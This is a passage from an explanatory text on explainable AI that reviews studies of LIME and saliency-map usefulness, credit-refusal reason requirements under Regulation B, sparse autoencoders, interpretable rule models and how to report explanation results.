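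Larger networks do not consistently produce better-located explanations. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared 11 image networks with between 7 million and 303 million adjustable values, using five explainers (not including LIME) and three datasets with marked regions. They made 90 comparisons of networks of different sizes within the same family. The largest network had significantly better-located explanations in only 11, a smaller one matched or beat it in 31, and there was no significant difference in the other 48. Most of the differences were small.

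One of their scores takes as many of the highest-ranked pixels as the marked region contains and reports the share that falls inside it. The marked share of the image is again the score to expect from a random ranking:

| Dataset | AUC of the networks | Image area marked | Top pixels inside the marked region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 on chest X-rays | 0.98–1.00 | 18.1% | 19.5–37.7% |
| Cats and dogs | 0.85–1.00 | 29.7% | 29.3–45.8% |
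| Collapsed lung on chest X-rays | 0.77–0.87 | 1.4% | 0.9–3.3% |

The networks predicted collapsed lungs reasonably well, but the explanations located the marked region little better than chance. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on something else in the X-rays, such as imaging artefacts. They also note that the marked regions are tiny, so a small error in location greatly affects the result, and that useful clinical evidence can lie outside them. The explainers may also have failed. Removing the marked region, and separately other regions of the same size, would help distinguish these possibilities. If the output fell much further without the marked region than without the others, the network must be using it, and the explanations missed it.

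## Acting on the explanation or choosing another method

LIME is most useful when someone has to decide whether to keep a model that relies on a single feature it shouldn't be using. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in 2016 with a deliberately bad classifier.

### Snow behind the wolves

They trained the classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It was a logistic regression whose inputs came from an early layer of Inception, an image network trained by Google. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

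Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were correct. The two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

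| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no comparison group, and answering the same questions twice may have made some students suspicious. Twelve students had mentioned snow before seeing any explanation, but at least 13 others mentioned it only afterwards, and the repeated questions probably don't explain all of that increase.

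The task suited LIME because the explanation only had to rank one feature first. The size of that feature's coefficient and the minor features didn't matter, since nobody would use this classifier whether snow accounted for 60% or 90% of an output. The students could recognise the fault without understanding the network because they knew that snow is not part of a wolf. LIME could also grey out the snow, because snow fills whole patches of a photograph.

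If LIME had highlighted the animals' ears instead of the snow, the students would have had no such grounds for a decision, because the classifier might have used the ears or LIME might have been wrong. An explanation that highlights the animal is therefore a poor reason to trust the classifier, even though one that highlights snow is a good reason to look for a fault.

Ribeiro and colleagues got similar results with the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers. They compared it with a version trained without many of the misleading words. The original was more accurate on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on websites about the same two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Online workers who saw explanations from both usually picked the one that did better on the websites. In another experiment, workers improved the original by marking words to delete before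 retraining. Three rounds took each chain of workers just under 11 minutes in total.

### When explanations do not help

Explanations help people much less when they have to judge a single output and no feature is obviously illegitimate. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports a randomized trial in which 1,058 online workers guessed people's ages from photographs. Some saw only the photograph. Others also saw a neural network's guess, with or without a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered. The maps came from that network, a different network trained to use the background, or a random generator.

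| What the person saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Network's guess | 8.4 |
| Network's guess and its own map | 8.0 |
| Network's guess and the other network's map | 8.5 |
| Network's guess and a random map | 8.7 |

The network's guess helped, but adding a map made no significant difference, whatever its quality. Bad maps didn't significantly reduce people's trust either, which Chu and colleagues measured by how closely people followed the network's guess. These results are imprecise, so moderate effects on trust remain possible. Participants rated even random maps 4.71 out of 7 on average for how clear and reasonable they seemed, compared with 5.37 for the network's own maps. When the network was presented as a teammate called Pat, with no map, the average error was also 8.0 years.

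Some participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wall behind the person. They may have been right to keep using the guesses, which came from the same fairly accurate network in every group. The trial used maps made with integrated gradients, so it doesn't test LIME directly, but it shows that many people will not reject a bad explanation on their own.

A faithful explanation can also lead people to accept a wrong output. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then label them again while seeing a classifier's answers. They analysed 286 participants in nine groups, which differed in the classifier's accuracy (97%, 76% or 3%) and in whether four influential words, four random words or no words were highlighted.

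A few words dominated the outputs of the most accurate classifier, a neural network. Its top-ranked word alone was enough to reproduce its answer for 97% of the tweets, compared with 58% for a random word. These are the average trust scores that participants reported:

| Classifier's accuracy | Influential words | Random words | No highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
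| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did, and none of the explanations raised trust. But people's behaviour didn't match their answers. When the 97%-accurate classifier was wrong and a participant had been right, the participant switched to the wrong label 36% of the time with faithful highlighting, 17% with random highlighting and 6% with none. These figures rest on few cases, because the classifier made only about one error per participant. Papenmeier and colleagues also call the measure ambiguous. The result is plausible, though. If a network wrongly labels a tweet as offensive because of one word, highlighting that word gives the reader a reason to agree.

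Someone deciding when to rely on a network needs to know where it will fail. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, tested how well people could predict this from explanations. Each of the 166 participants (168 according to the methods section) saw explanations from LIME, Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants estimated how often the image network ResNet-50 was right. They also judged which of six new photographs it would classify correctly.

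Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the three groups. The accuracy estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with guided backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME. Participants misjudged 37% of the new photographs with Grad-CAM and about 40% with LIME. All three groups received explanations, so the study can't show whether any of the methods helped. If the network classified three quarters of the photographs correctly, someone who always answered "correct" would have misjudged only 25%.

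Kares and colleagues also found that computed scores poorly predicted how useful explanations were to people. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven computed measures, but Grad-CAM gave people the most accurate estimates.

Examples of a model's mistakes may help more than another explanation of a correct output. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) gave 46 people, mostly new to such tools, LIME or SHAP explanations of a neural network that sorted homes by price. People predicted the network's answers better when they also saw inputs it had misclassified, along with altered inputs that it put in a different class. In a trial run, participants had relied on their own ideas about features such as the crime rate instead of reading the chart, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. Someone checking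 an explanation could also hide the feature names at first, then restore them.

### Short lists of reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons. Under Regulation B, the statement must "indicate the principal reason(s)". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason.

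The interpretation accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or below the average of all applicants. The two comparisons can give different answers, as in this made-up example of a score that adds up points:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
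|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 28 |

The applicant is 10 points short on income and 15 on length of residence compared with people who just passed, so residence is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 25 points short on income and 18 on residence, so income is the main reason. For an additive score, these gaps are the Shapley values with the sign reversed, and the comparison group determines what replaces a missing feature. The lender should choose the group before looking at the results.

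A neural network's score is rarely a simple sum of feature contributions, so the lender needs another way to find the reasons for a refusal. Suppose a network refuses anyone who has either a recent default or very high debts, and an applicant has both. If the explainer ranks the debts first and the refusal letter mentions only them, the applicant may pay them off and be refused again because of the default. The lender can avoid this by testing the leading features in pairs.

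If a bankruptcy alone caused the refusal, a lender that adds three minor factors to fill the list could lead the applicant to spend months on changes that make no difference. The interpretation requires lenders to disclose any factor that triggers an automatic refusal.

Errors of sign also matter. A lender's rejection letter may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether it was too short. If the explainer gets the sign wrong, the letter can list a factor that counted in the applicant's favour, and the applicant has no way to notice.

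### What regulators accept

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) bars lenders from using a complex algorithm if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for an adverse decision. An endnote adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This description fits both LIME and SHAP, though the endnote names neither.

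The CFPB withdrew this circular in May 2025, along with many other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency cited a general policy of issuing guidance only when it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens. It did not dispute the point about approximation, and it described the withdrawals as not necessarily final.

The duty to give principal reasons did not depend on the circular and still applies. Regulation B changed in July 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concern other matters, such as the test for unintended discrimination. A lender that uses LIME or SHAP must still give accurate reasons, though it has less official advice on how to check them.

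Banks also have to manage the risks of their models more generally. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and two other US regulators replaced their earlier guidance with a risk-based approach. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026), the new guidance applies to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. It would therefore cover a large bank's credit-scoring network.

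*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), written for the Bank for International Settlements, also describes limited explainability as a significant problem for financial firms and regulators, particularly in critical uses. The Swiss banking-law site CDBF notes that the most powerful models are often the least explainable, especially when a bank builds on another company's language model.

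Whoever controls a model can influence what its explanations show, so an audit should not rest on explanations alone.

### Choosing a method when a few features dominate

The most direct way to test a suspected feature is to change it and run the network again. For the wolf classifier, this would mean replacing the snow in the wolf photographs with grass and adding snow behind huskies. LIME can suggest which feature to test, but the network's outputs for the edited photographs show whether the change affects its predictions.

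Well-chosen edits to an image can also distinguish between possibilities that LIME cannot. When LIME highlights a patch of snow, the classifier could be responding to snow or just to brightness. Replacing the snow with equally bright sand would show which. The tester should also make a similar edit that ought not to matter, such as swapping one kind of grass for another, to check whether the network is reacting to signs of editing.

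The number of edited inputs limits what a negative result can show. If editing the feature never changes the class in n independently chosen photographs, it could still change the class in up to about 3/n of similar photographs, at 95% confidence. With 60 photographs, that limit is 5%.

For a question such as "Would the bankruptcy alone have led to this refusal?", a sufficient subset is the better choice.

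Researchers with access to the inside of a network have another option, which is to build a surrogate of some of its components. Each layer of a network passes a long list of numbers, h, to the next. A tool called a sparse autoencoder rewrites this list as

h = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e.

Here b is a constant list, each d is a learned pattern, each a is the strength of that pattern, and e is the part the patterns don't reproduce. For any one input, most strengths are zero, so a person has only a few patterns to examine. Removing one pattern and running the rest of the network shows how much that pattern affects the output.

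The error e has to be part of the result. The simplest way to measure its effect is to run the network without e and compare the output with the original. Suppose this changes the score of the earlier logistic network from 6 to 5.4. An error of 0.6 is small next to the 8 points from the dominant feature but more than half of the 1 point from each minor feature, so the surrogate would be good enough to study the dominant feature but not the minor ones. The patterns also need names. Someone who names one "snow" after looking at a few photographs is judging whether the name is plausible, so the name needs its own intervention test.

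### Using an interpretable model instead

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly, rather than opaque models with separate explanations. She reasoned that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, while one that doesn't match is wrong for some inputs. She also argued that interpretable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones on tables whose columns have clear meanings.

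Three years earlier, Ribeiro and colleagues had argued for explaining opaque models. They pointed out that a linear model limited to five or ten features can work for some medical decisions but is unsuitable for text. Requiring interpretability can reduce accuracy, flexibility or efficiency. This is clearly true of language models, because nobody knows how to write a short list of rules that translates a document or answers arbitrary questions.

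Recent evidence on medical tables mostly supports Rudin. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, trained small neural networks on three medical datasets, then searched for short sets of if-then rules that imitated the networks' answers. They trained on the middle of each dataset and also tested on patients with extreme values. These are the results when the middle contained 90% of the data:

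| Dataset | Network, familiar data | Rules, familiar data | Network, extreme values | Rules, extreme values | Average number of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97.9% | 96.1% | 88.7% | 93.7% | 1.9 |
| Heart disease | 88.0% | 86.8% | 74.4% | 83.1% | 6.5 |
| Diabetes | 72.6% | 71.6% | 69.7% | 70.7% | 13.9 |

Across all three ways of dividing the data, the network was more accurate on familiar data in eight of nine comparisons, usually by a small margin, while the rules were more accurate on extreme values in seven of nine. For breast cancer, about two conditions were enough for the rules to come within two percentage points of the network's accuracy. When so few features determine a decision, replacing the network with readable rules may reduce accuracy very little.

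The rules may not explain the network. With two classes, two models with accuracies p and q disagree on at least |p − q| of the cases and at most (1 − p) + (1 − q), if that sum is below 1. For breast cancer, the rules and the network therefore disagree on between 1.8% and 6% of familiar cases. For diabetes, the range is 1% to 55.8%, so similar accuracy is almost no evidence that the rules follow the network. A hospital could use the rules in place of the network, but it should measure how often the two agree before using the rules to explain the network's outputs.

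The network may not be necessary. Kodavanti and colleagues also searched for rules that predicted the original labels directly, and with the same preference for short rules, these were about as accurate. The study covers only three tables and small networks with standard settings, so a better opaque model might have a larger advantage in accuracy. For a similar table, it makes sense to train an interpretable model first and use an opaque one only if the gain in accuracy justifies the extra work of checking its explanations. For text and images, an opaque network is often the only practical choice.

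### What to report

A reader should be able to tell what the analyst explained, how, and which parts of the explanation passed a test. For the logistic network with one dominant feature, a report could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output explained | Probability of 0.998, with all three features present |
| Altered copies | All eight combinations of features, with equal weights |
| Attributions | z₁ 0.934, z₂ 0.029, z₃ 0.029 |
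| Surrogate's output at the input | 1.02 |
| Fit over all copies | R² 0.999, root mean squared error 0.017 |
| Fit over copies that keep z₁ | R² −6.0 |
| Output after removal | 0.119 without z₁, 0.993 without z₂, 0.993 without z₃ |
| Output with one feature | 0.982 with z₁ alone |
| Variation between runs | None, because the copies include every combination |
| Conclusion | z₁ accounts for most of this output. At this input, z₂ and z₃ matter less than their attributions suggest. |

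A chart of the three attributions would not show that the surrogate's output is 1.02, an impossible probability, or that removing z₂ lowers the network's output by only about a seventh of z₂'s attribution.

A report on a real network should identify the versions of the network and the explanation software, and state the number of copies, the distance measure, the kernel width and what replaces a missing feature. It should show how the attributions vary over repeated runs and give the total effect of any features left off the list. If two columns carry nearly the same information, it should give their joint attribution. It should also include the result of a dry run with a planted feature.

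The analyst should also disclose the settings and methods they tried and rejected. Someone who runs LIME at ten kernel widths and publishes only the most sensible-looking result has selected for plausibility, even if every number in the report is correct. Choosing the settings in advance or publishing all ten results avoids this.

The analyst should report what the reader needs to make a decision. A developer may need only to know that the classifier relies on snow, and to see the results for the edited photographs. A loan applicant needs to know what would have to change for the lender to approve the loan, including any reason that would still lead to a refusal if another were fixed. If the removal tests contradict the explanation, the analyst should report the contradiction and leave out the ranking.
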